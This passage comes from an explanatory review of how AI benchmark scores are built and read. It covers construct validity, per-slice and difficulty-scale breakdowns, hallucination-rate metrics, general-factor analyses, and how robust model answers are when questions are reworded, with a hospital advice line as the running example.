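| Uses convenience sampling | 12.3% exclusively, another 27.0% in part | 38% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | none given |

The first four shares are therefore rough. The paper's codebook gives 225 contested definitions and 203 agreed ones, which would put the contested share nearer 53%, so the data support nothing more precise than "about half". The 16.0% probably depends less on the coder's judgment, because it only requires checking whether a paper reports a margin of error.

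When a term's definition is contested, people can read different things into the same score. If a model scores 95% for "harmlessness", one buyer may think it refuses to help build weapons, while another may think its health advice is safe. The test may cover only one of these, or neither.

Scores for composite abilities have the same problem as weighted averages. Bean and colleagues give the example of "agentic capabilities", which combine abilities such as recognising a user's intent and producing structured output. Two models could get the same total score even though one misunderstands users and the other makes formatting mistakes. A developer could fix the formatting with a small piece of software, but misunderstandings are much harder to fix.

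A score on artificial tasks supports claims about those tasks, but claims about real work need further evidence. Bean and colleagues count writing a database query from a plain-language request as a complete real-world task, because people use models for this. They class shopping on a mock website as partly realistic, and answering questions about the beliefs of characters in an invented conversation as a constructed task. 28.5% of the benchmarks use only constructed tasks.

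Convenience sampling means using whatever data is easily available. For example, a benchmark may reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score would not show that a model can handle larger numbers. Convenience sampling also leaves to chance how much each kind of question counts toward the average score.

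Without an uncertainty estimate, readers can't tell whether a one-point lead is a real difference or luck.

### Which recommendations help to split a score

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders define the ability being tested, measure only that ability, use a representative set of tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the test's validity. Four of these eight recommendations are directly relevant to disaggregated evaluation.

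Defining the ability includes naming its parts and measuring them separately. The paper suggests random or stratified sampling to make the tasks representative. Stratified sampling means deciding in advance how many questions to take from each slice, so that emergencies don't end up with only a handful. Statistical comparison includes reporting the sample size and a margin of error, and a deployer needs both for every slice. Error analysis can uncover slices that nobody thought to define, such as the questions about children among B's dosing errors.

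Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its makers said that the difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem with how much of each skill it requires. A tester could then see whether a model fails because it misreads questions or reasons badly. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people use it as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

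Many benchmark builders already report scores for subsets of the test, such as levels of difficulty. In the codebook, 363 entries include such scores and 91 do not. This detail is therefore often available when a benchmark comes out, but people drop it when they quote the headline score. The builders' subsets may still not be the ones a hospital needs.

### Limits of the review

The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the review does not cover the newest tests. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review and those published in specialist journals, which could include important medical ones. The AI screening may also have excluded some relevant papers, since it wrongly rejected one of the nine relevant papers in a check of 50.

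The reviewers judged how papers describe tests and did not run any models. A careful test may have a poor write-up, and a test with a vague definition may still separate good models from bad ones. The review therefore doesn't show how many scores are wrong, or by how much.

Some summaries of the review claim more than it found. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), states that around half of the benchmarks tried to measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them. Bean, Hafner and colleagues wrote much the same for a general audience in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*. But the review found that 78.2% of papers defined what they measured and that about half of those definitions were contested, which is a different problem. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the review accurately, but argues that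 many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence of it. The review mostly documents missing evidence of validity, which doesn't show that the benchmarks are invalid.

### Tests of the tests

To find out whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest, researchers have to compare models' scores. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a team that includes Jacobs and Wallach, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 benchmarks for the main analysis. They grouped the benchmarks by the ability or behaviour that each was supposed to measure and compared how they ranked the models. (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) approaches the same problem with factor models, which estimate underlying abilities from many scores.)

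Tests of capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning mostly ranked models similarly. This supports the view that a flawed test can still rank models correctly. But rankings from knowledge tests often matched those from reasoning tests as closely as they matched those from other knowledge tests, so a separate "reasoning score" may add little information. One possible explanation is that a general ability drives most of the scores, which the analysis did not adjust for.

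Results from safety tests agreed much less. The correlation between model rankings on two tests of bias, or on two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, was often near or below zero. "Bias" may cover several unrelated behaviours, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these tests are badly made. But a buyer can't assume that a model with a good score on one bias test would do well on another.

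When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a widely used bias test, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

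A comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests also found that a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared subject did. Tests that used a language model to grade free-text answers produced especially similar rankings. Part of a model's score may therefore reflect how well its answers suit the grader, which is construct-irrelevant variance in Messick's sense.

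Averaging over safety tests can also hide a trade-off. Models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model refuses harmless ones. A model that refuses too much and one that refuses too little could get the same combined score, although they would cause very different problems for a hospital.

### More realistic medical tests

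Builders of medical benchmarks have been moving away from exam questions. *Medmarks* (2026), which presents a collection of open medical benchmarks, describes two of the newer ones. HealthBench uses realistic conversations, with questions and marking criteria designed by clinicians, but it covers only conversations. MedHELM combines 37 benchmarks that aim to represent real medical work, but only 13 of its 35 underlying datasets are public, so outsiders can't fully repeat the evaluation. *Medmarks* itself uses only open data, which excludes hospital records that researchers need permission to see. Builders often have to give up some realism or some openness, because the most realistic data comes from patients.

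*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) partly defends the builders. It attributes the gap between test results and real use to unstated assumptions rather than poor test design. A test may assume, for example, that a patient describes the problem clearly in a single message, or that a high score indicates a good outcome. Some of these assumptions can't be checked with any benchmark. On this view, as on Alaa and colleagues', a hospital needs evidence from its own setting. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results, which would keep patient data private.

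Deployers can also inspect the questions themselves. *BenchBrowser* (2026) offers a tool that finds the test items relevant to an intended use. A hospital could use it to check whether a "medical" benchmark contains any questions like those its callers ask. To calculate accuracy on those questions, the hospital would also need each model's score on every one. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that benchmark builders should publish such scores as standard practice, and Desai and colleagues have released theirs. With these data, anyone can regroup the questions and calculate scores for subsets that the builders never reported.

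## Re-analysis of test results by subject and difficulty

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) regroups the questions in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using results from 36 models in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and OLMo families. It examines whether a model's overall accuracy fairly summarizes how it does on the different topics within a test.

### How evenly a model performs

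Benchmarks often lack suitable topic labels, so the researchers used an algorithm that groups questions if the model's predicted probabilities for their answers are similar. Grouping the questions by the similarity of their text instead gave much the same results (a correlation of 0.90).

They then calculated a measure called HARMONY. Let slice $k$ have a share $w_k$ of the questions and accuracy $a_k$, let $\bar a$ be the overall accuracy, and let there be $K$ slices. Then

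$$g_k = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{a_k-\bar a}{b}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad p_k=\frac{w_k\,g_k}{\sum_j w_j\,g_j},\qquad \text{HARMONY}=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_k p_k\ln p_k .$$

The first step gives each slice a closeness score $g_k$, which is 1 if the slice's accuracy equals the average and falls towards 0 as it moves away. The second multiplies each score by the slice's size and rescales the results into weights that add up to 1. The third calculates the entropy of these weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. HARMONY is 1 if every slice has the same weight and near 0 if one slice has almost all of it. The bandwidth $b$ sets how quickly $g_k$ falls with distance from the average. It is 1.48 times the median distance of the slices' accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 2 percentage points.

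For the invented assistants A and B, the formula gives these weights:

| Slice | Share of test | A: accuracy | A: weight $p_k$ | B: accuracy | B: weight $p_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 97% | 0.750 | 93% | 0.836 |
| Drug dosing | 25% | 86% | 0.249 | 86% | 0.096 |
| Emergencies | 5% | 60% | 0.001 | 90% | 0.067 |
| **HARMONY** | | | **0.52** | | **0.51** |

A's accuracy varies by 37 points across slices and B's by only 7, yet they get almost the same HARMONY score, mainly because the bandwidth adapts to each model's own spread. It is 16 points for A and 4 for B, so a gap that counts as large for B would count as small for A. With a bandwidth of 10 points for both, A would get 0.49 and B 0.65. Slice sizes also affect the score. Even a model with identical accuracy in all three slices would get only 0.68 on this test, because 70% of the questions are routine.

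A model can have a high HARMONY value and still perform poorly. On a set of college biology questions, the smallest Qwen3 model had the highest HARMONY of its family (0.95) because it was about equally poor in each of three topics, scoring 46–51%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting HARMONY next to accuracy, and they don't intend it to replace the results for each topic.

The measure is more useful for comparing benchmarks. The researchers removed between 5% and 50% of each test's questions, choosing ones that were very similar to others and removing the most where HARMONY was low. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on tests with high HARMONY, such as BoolQ (yes/no questions), but often shifted by a statistically significant amount on tests with low HARMONY, such as PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research). The pattern was the same when the researchers removed an equal share from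 every test, so the larger shifts were not due only to losing more questions.

A model's accuracy on PubMedQA therefore depends partly on how many similar questions the benchmark's makers included. Removing some of those questions doesn't necessarily produce the right score, because the remaining mix may be no closer to the mix of questions in deployment.

Larger models do not necessarily perform more evenly. They had lower HARMONY than smaller models in the Qwen and Llama families, but higher in the Gemma and OLMo families.

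On 102 college physics questions, Qwen3-14B scored 70% overall and the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 59%, but the smaller model did better on special relativity (71% against 57%) and electromagnetism (83% against 67%). The paper presents these as strengths that the overall score hides. But the smaller model got 10 of 14 relativity questions right against 8, and 5 of 6 electromagnetism questions against 4, so the two leads total only three questions, too few to be convincing. Its weakness on a topic labelled "physics phenomena and application" is more convincing. It got only 2 of 17 questions right, which would happen about once in 12,000 tries if its real accuracy there were 59%.

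### Knowing and guessing

Accuracy treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" alike, although a nurse who gets the second knows to look elsewhere. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test by Artificial Analysis that separates them. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models can't search for anything, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model then marks each answer as correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or not attempted ($a$). With these letters standing for the number of answers of each type,

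$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a},\qquad \text{index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate measures how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partially correct one. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Results from November 2025 show how much the two can differ. The last two columns follow from the first two if one ignores partially correct answers.

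| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the four because it declined far more questions. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. Declining is valuable if the system passes those questions to a search tool or a person, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the answers Haiku gives.

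A year later, leading models differed even more. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1…* (October 2026) reported hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index…* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, an earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, took first place on the index while guessing even more than GPT-5.1, which had a rate of 81%.

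High accuracy and frequent guessing can go together. On Artificial Analysis' 2026 *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the most accurate model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with 67% accuracy and an index of 43. The index is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so Fable 5.1 must have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 73% of those it didn't get right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the same leaderboard, at 1%. A model that declined every question would be useless, but it would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index of 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original study.

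These rates come from very hard questions answered without access to search, so 59% is a poor guide to how often GPT-6.2 Astra misleads someone who asks an ordinary question. Readers also can't assume that it is comparable to other figures with the same name. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own launch page for GPT-6 Astra gave a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% and, about three hours later, 2%. A buyer would need to know which questions each figure covers and what its denominator is.

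The best model also depends on the subject. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Claude 4.1 Opus, then first overall, led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital that picked the overall leader would have passed over the best model for health questions. The leaderboard's current breakdown colours each model from red to green according to how it compares with the others in a subject. The colours help readers choose between models, but the top-ranked model in health could still get many health questions wrong.

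### Errors on easy questions

People often decide what to delegate by how hard a task seems. Someone who sees a model add two 50-digit numbers will probably trust it with 3,913 + 92. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is safe in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families five types of task: addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and editing or reformatting text. They scored each item's difficulty as the number of people out of 100 expected to fail it. They recorded whether a model was right, was wrong or avoided answering, and averaged the results over 15 wordings of the prompt.

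Models made more errors on items that people find harder, but Zhou and colleagues found no difficulty level at which the models could be trusted to answer correctly. The only near-exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on easy science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% even on the easiest items. Larger models with more training from human feedback were right more often, but they also avoided fewer questions, and many of the answers they gave instead were plausible but wrong.

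These models date from 2020 to 2023, and the figures describe only that generation. The 4% rate for Gemini 4 Argon shows that a strong model no longer has to answer everything. Human difficulty is also a useful guide only within limits. NIST found that the question-writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models. A likely reason is that all of those questions are hard for people. People can judge the difference in difficulty between a three-digit sum and a hundred-digit one much better than the difference between two graduate chemistry problems.

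### Difficulty on 18 scales

Questions can also be hard for different reasons, since one may need only obscure knowledge and another only reasoning. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single difficulty score with 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, picking out relevant information and understanding other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. For example, suppose a reader is told that Anne moved Sally's marble while Sally was away, and must say where Sally will look for it. This question might be level 4 for understanding other people's minds and level 0 for working with numbers.

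GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample (an average correlation of 0.86). The researchers then built an ability profile for each of 15 models in four steps:

1. Run the model on all the questions.
2. Take one scale, and at each level keep only the questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. This reduces the chance that a failure on, say, a science question is really a failure of logic.
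3. Plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve.
4. Record the level at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's ability on that scale.

Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and got 62% of the relevant questions right. If the test-makers had repeated the hardest questions hundreds of times, its accuracy would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The number of hard questions in a test therefore affects a model's ability much less than its average accuracy.

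Profiles can suggest why a model fails. If its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. The profiles also showed that models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and mathematics, picking out relevant information, and understanding minds, while knowledge depended mostly on model size.

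Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model to predict its probability of answering a given question correctly. Each statistical model uses the question's 18 ratings and how hard the answer is to guess. They measured discrimination with the AUROC, which is the chance that a question the language model gets right receives a higher predicted probability than one it gets wrong. Random predictions would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. They measured calibration by the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

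| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

A language model that the researchers trained to make the same predictions did equally well on familiar tasks (0.84) but worse on new ones (0.79). It needed 300 hours of computing for each model, compared with four seconds. Using average accuracy as the prediction gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every question gets the same probability.

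This is the most direct evidence that a breakdown contains information that the average lacks, but it also shows how much remains unpredictable. A hospital's night line would be like a new benchmark, where an AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one question the model answers correctly and one it gets wrong, the prediction would rank them in the wrong order one time in four. The hospital could use such predictions to decide which questions go to a nurse first, but it would not be safe to leave the rest unchecked. The drop on new benchmarks was also larger for the reasoning models than for the others. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, so the same figures may not hold for the models of late 2026.

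The curves partly show whether newer models have a safe range of easy questions. On some scales, including the one for recognising what one does and doesn't know, the curves are steep, and success is very predictable at low and high levels. On others, such as knowledge of the social sciences, they are flatter. The slope matters because an ability is only the level at which a model succeeds half the time. If two models both have an ability of 4.3 but their logistic curves have slopes of 2 and 0.7, the first succeeds 99% of the time at level 2 and the second 83%. A user in a high-stakes setting needs to know the level at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, which can't be worked out from the profile's single number for each scale.

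The scales are also hard to compare with each other. Each step up a scale is supposed to mean that roughly a tenth as many people in the world could answer. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked this against people's results on school tests such as PISA and on other tests. They found that the steps need a different size on each scale. After the correction, AI's knowledge compared better with people's than its other abilities did. Because test-takers are not typical of humanity, the researchers had a language model estimate how everyone else would do, so their corrections depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

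### The case for one number

The best argument for an overall score is that a model's results on different tests are closely related. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's combined scale in November 2026, up from the previous best of 169. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a 5-point lead equals roughly four months of progress.

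*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* examines what such a general score captures, using the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which used the same leaderboard but first removed redundant models, also found a general factor, which explained 66% of the variation in scores.

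A general factor leaves out more for some tasks than for others. Scores on "Penguins in a Table" and on a task about coloured objects had a correlation of 0.93, so one is a good substitute for the other. But scores on "Web of Lies", a puzzle about who is telling the truth, and on a task about sports had a correlation of only 0.11, so a model's score on one would hardly help predict its score on the other.

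The thesis argues that the general factor is illusory, a stand-in for model size, but its figures support a weaker conclusion. Size explained slightly less than half of the variation in the factor, and removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Something besides the number of parameters, possibly better training data, also makes a model good at many tasks.

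As an alternative, the thesis proposes a model in which size influences several separate abilities. The three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first is strongest in simple counting and parsing, the second in tasks that need reasoning steps or a feel for meaning, and the third in keeping track of several steps. Separating these abilities is more informative than using one factor. Predictions based on them for a task left out of the analysis had a lower average error than those from an existing method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant, so the number of abilities remains uncertain.

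Even a perfect general factor would not show a user where a particular model fails. Correlations between tests describe differences between models, while the user of one model needs to know about differences between questions. Suppose that five medical assistants have the following accuracies:

| Assistant | Routine questions | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 59% |
| 2 | 95% | 55% |
| 3 | 90% | 50% |
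| 4 | 85% | 45% |
| 5 | 80% | 40% |

The correlation between the columns is 1, and one factor explains all the differences between the assistants. An index would rank them correctly for both types of question. But all five score 40 points lower on emergency questions, and the index can't show this because they share the weakness.

### Weak slices that appear by chance

The more groups of questions a researcher examines separately, the more likely it is that at least one will have a low score by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 42 topics, and a test has 50 questions per topic. The chance of scoring 80% or less is about 2.5% on any one topic, but about 65% on at least one of the 42. A researcher who reported the worst topic as a hidden weakness would usually be mistaking random variation for a real difference.

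Researchers usually demand stronger evidence when making many comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the researcher could flag a topic only if the model got at least 13 of its 50 questions wrong. But this rule would miss most real weaknesses of moderate size. If the model's true error rate on a topic were 20%, twice the usual rate, the rule would flag that topic only about 19% of the time. In medicine, missing a weak topic may do far more harm than investigating a sound one. It is better to treat a low score as a reason to write more questions on that topic, and to judge the model only on those. The same check would suit the 17 physics questions on which Qwen3-4B did so badly, because an algorithm had formed that group using models' predictions on the same test.

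Regrouping alone can't make up for missing labels or questions. If nobody recorded which dosing questions were about children, an analyst can add the labels afterwards, as GPT-4o did for the 18 scales, or use an algorithm to look for clusters. But if every question mentions the patient's other medicines, regrouping can't show what a model does when a caller forgets to mention that she takes blood thinners. To find out, somebody has to write questions that leave out that information and run the model on them.

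## Experiments that reword the same question

One caller to the night line asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" Another says, "I take warfarin, my back is killing me and there's ibuprofen in the cupboard, so is that all right?" Both need the same answer, but a benchmark that includes only one of these wordings can't show whether an assistant would answer both callers correctly.

Researchers can test whether wording affects a model's answers by writing several versions of a benchmark question, all with the same meaning and correct answer, and comparing the model's scores on them. If the model gets one version right and another wrong, the obvious explanation is the wording. It is also possible that the rewording changed the question's meaning, that the grader scored an answer incorrectly, or that the model answered differently by chance.

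### BenchDrift

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchDrift, an IBM tool that automates these experiments. The researchers took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and MATH-Hard (difficult mathematics). One language model wrote variants of each problem and a second discarded those it classified as having a different answer, which left about 20 variants per problem on average. The researchers gave these to eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, and a third language model marked the results.

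One GSM8K problem is to work out the total thickness of four books on a shelf from a description of each. The variants included a politer version, one set in an artist's studio and one that broke the problem into a series of smaller questions. Microsoft's Phi-4 model solved the original and the first two of these variants, but its response to the last was that it didn't have enough information.

The tool reports a range around each score. The worst case counts a problem as solved only if the model solves it in every wording, and the best case counts it if the model solves it in at least one.

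| Model and benchmark | Every wording | Original wording | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GSM8K | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU | 23.4% | 81.2% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 14.2% | 54.8% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-Hard | 0.0% | 9.0% | 46.6% |

Across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the worst and best cases were 74.7 points apart on average.

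The type of rewording mattered a great deal. Splitting a problem into smaller questions turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, while adding blank space did so for 11.7%. The models largely agreed on which types were hardest (an average rank correlation of 0.77), so a tester with little time could concentrate on a few. The models' confidence, measured by the probabilities they gave to the words of their original answers, only partly predicted which answers would stay correct. After rewording, 38.1% of the correct answers in the lowest confidence band became wrong, compared with 18.5% in the highest.

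Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because strong models lose far more correct answers than they gain. That imbalance is mostly due to where the models start, since a model at 95% can gain at most 5 points and one at 9% can lose at most 9. But on GSM8K and MMLU, the two strongest models had the narrowest score ranges.

### The worst and the best of many wordings

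A worst-case score depends heavily on how many wordings the tester tries. If a model succeeds on a share $p$ of wordings, independently each time, it passes all $n$ of them with probability $p^n$. For a model that succeeds on 97% of wordings, this gives:

| Number of wordings | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing all of them | 97% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 22% |

A tester could make this model look as bad as they liked by adding variants. BenchDrift shows the same effect. Testing one variant per problem revealed only 30% of the problems on which a model's result could change, while five revealed 74% and ten 93%. MMLU problems also had more variants than problems from the other benchmarks, so worst-case scores on different benchmarks are not comparable.

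Phi-4's drop from 93.4% to 38.2% is less alarming than it looks. The paper gives the average number of variants per problem as about 20 in one place and about 13 in another. Even with 13, a model with an independent 93.4% chance of solving each wording would solve the original and all the variants on only 38% of problems. The worst-case score alone therefore gives no reason to think that Phi-4 does worse on a typical rewording than on the original.

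Marking errors accumulate in the same way. If the marker wrongly rejects one correct answer in 100, a perfect model will seem to fail at least one of 20 wordings on 18% of problems.

The best case has the opposite problem, because guessing can inflate it. A program that picks at random among four options each time would be right at least once in 21 attempts on 99.8% of questions. Mistral-7B's best-case score of 92.4% on MMLU is therefore poor evidence of hidden knowledge, although Thakur and colleagues interpret success on a reworded problem as a capability that the original wording was hiding.

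Lucky guesses are much less likely when a model has to write its own answer, as in *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 13 models and four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions. The researchers also tried to bring out hidden knowledge by having models paraphrase each question before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers to hard factual questions, which the researchers count as an improvement. However, GPT-3.5's correct answers rose only from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%, because it declined to answer far fewer questions. GPT-3.5 would have fallen from −30 to −56 on an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

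A worst case is still useful for finding failures. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to write paraphrases that make other models give false answers. Stronger models usually made fewer errors on any single paraphrase, but the search found wordings on which they failed. A hospital could use such a search before deployment to discover what can go wrong, but not how often callers would use the wordings that cause failures.

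### Accessibility profiles

Faghih and colleagues, in their October 2026 study, developed measures that depend less on the number of variants. They define the accessibility of a question $q$ as the probability that a model answers it correctly when someone picks a formulation $f$ at random from the reasonable ways of asking it, $D_q$:

$$A_q=\Pr_{f\sim D_q}[\text{the model answers } f \text{ correctly}].$$

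If a model gets 8 of 10 formulations right, the estimate is 0.8. The accessibility profile is the full set of these values, one for each question in the test. The study plots it as a reliability curve, which gives the share of questions that meet each requirement $\tau$:

$$R(\tau)=\Pr_q[A_q\ge\tau].$$

The curve's height just above $\tau=0$ is the share of questions that the model got right in at least one wording. Its height at $\tau=1$ is the share that the model got right in every wording, which the study calls the reliable share. The area under the curve equals the mean accessibility, the chance that the model correctly answers a random question in a random wording.

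Two further measures describe what happens when a model faces $k$ formulations of the same question:

$$\text{Access@}k=\mathbb{E}_q\big[1-(1-A_q)^k\big],\qquad \text{Reliable@}k=\mathbb{E}_q\big[A_q^{\,k}\big].$$

Access@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and Reliable@$k$ is the chance that all of them do. Suppose assistant D has a 90% chance of success on every question. Assistant E always succeeds on 90% of questions, however people word them, and always fails on the other 10%.

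| | Assistant D | Assistant E |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accessibility | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Access@5 | 0.99999 | 0.90 |
| Reliable@5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

D is better for writing code if a program can test each attempt and ask again after a failure. E is better if nobody checks the answers and they all have to be right. A caller who asks one question once has the same 90% chance of getting a right answer from either. With E, though, staff could learn which questions it fails and send those to a nurse.

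Adding formulations lowers BenchDrift's worst case, but it makes estimates of these measures more precise without biasing them. For example, when a model gets 8 of 10 formulations right, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no failure, so the estimate of Reliable@5 for that question is 22%. The reliable share tends to fall as formulations are added, because each one gives the model another chance to fail.

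Faghih and colleagues tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks, with a median of 7 to 10 formulations per question. The medians across models were as follows.

| Benchmark | Every formulation | Original wording | At least one formulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.8% | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 68.9% | 84.0% | 93.4% |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 58.2% | 74.2% | 84.1% |
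| MMLU (academic subjects) | 46.1% | 70.6% | 87.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 18.5% | 49.3% | 76.6% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.5% | 2.9% | 6.5% |

The study's best-known result concerns 118 pairs of models whose mean accessibility differed by no more than 2 points. In 53% of these pairs, one model was better on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. Such reversals are less surprising when the means are this close. With two attempts, for example, Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the mean, so if two models have the same mean, a lead on one measure is an equal deficit on the other. The size of the reversals is more informative. Only 11 were at least 2 points on both measures, and in 8 of those both differences were statistically significant.

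Some of those differences were large. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B had almost the same mean on MMLU, but Llama-3 8B was 10.0 points better on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points worse on Access@5. On the tool-use benchmark, GPT-5.4-Mini led the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B by 9.6 points on Reliable@5 and trailed it by 6.8 on Access@5. With retries, GPT-5.4-Mini would need an average of 1.5 attempts per solvable request and Qwen would need 1.9.

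Ordinary accuracy still ranks models much as the reliable share does. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's tau) was 0.83 to 0.93, depending on the benchmark. If no models tie, the two measures put only 3.5–8.5% of pairs in opposite orders. As in Zheng and Yang's comparisons, rankings are least certain when models have similar accuracy. Among 164 pairs with accuracies within 3 points, the more accurate model had the smaller reliable share in 40, and the difference was significant in 16.

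Averages can also stay the same while individual results change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wordings and when the researchers took its most common result across all wordings of each question. Yet the two results differed on 23% of the questions. Each result was correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of these differences may have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

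The same can happen when a developer updates a model. Faghih and colleagues compared six Qwen3 models with and without "thinking", in which the model reasons at length before it answers. On GSM8K, thinking raised average accuracy by 3 points and the reliable share by 8 points. On MMLU, it lowered accuracy by 3 points and the reliable share by 11 points. But the 8-billion-parameter version gained 6.2 points of accuracy on MMLU while its reliable share fell by 4.4 points. A hospital that approved such an update because accuracy rose would make its assistant less reliable for callers who word their questions differently.

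### Wording or chance?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model might give different answers to two versions of a question even if the wording had no effect. To separate the effect of wording from this randomness, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven versions of each question and collected five answers to each version. They used three benchmarks, for a total of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

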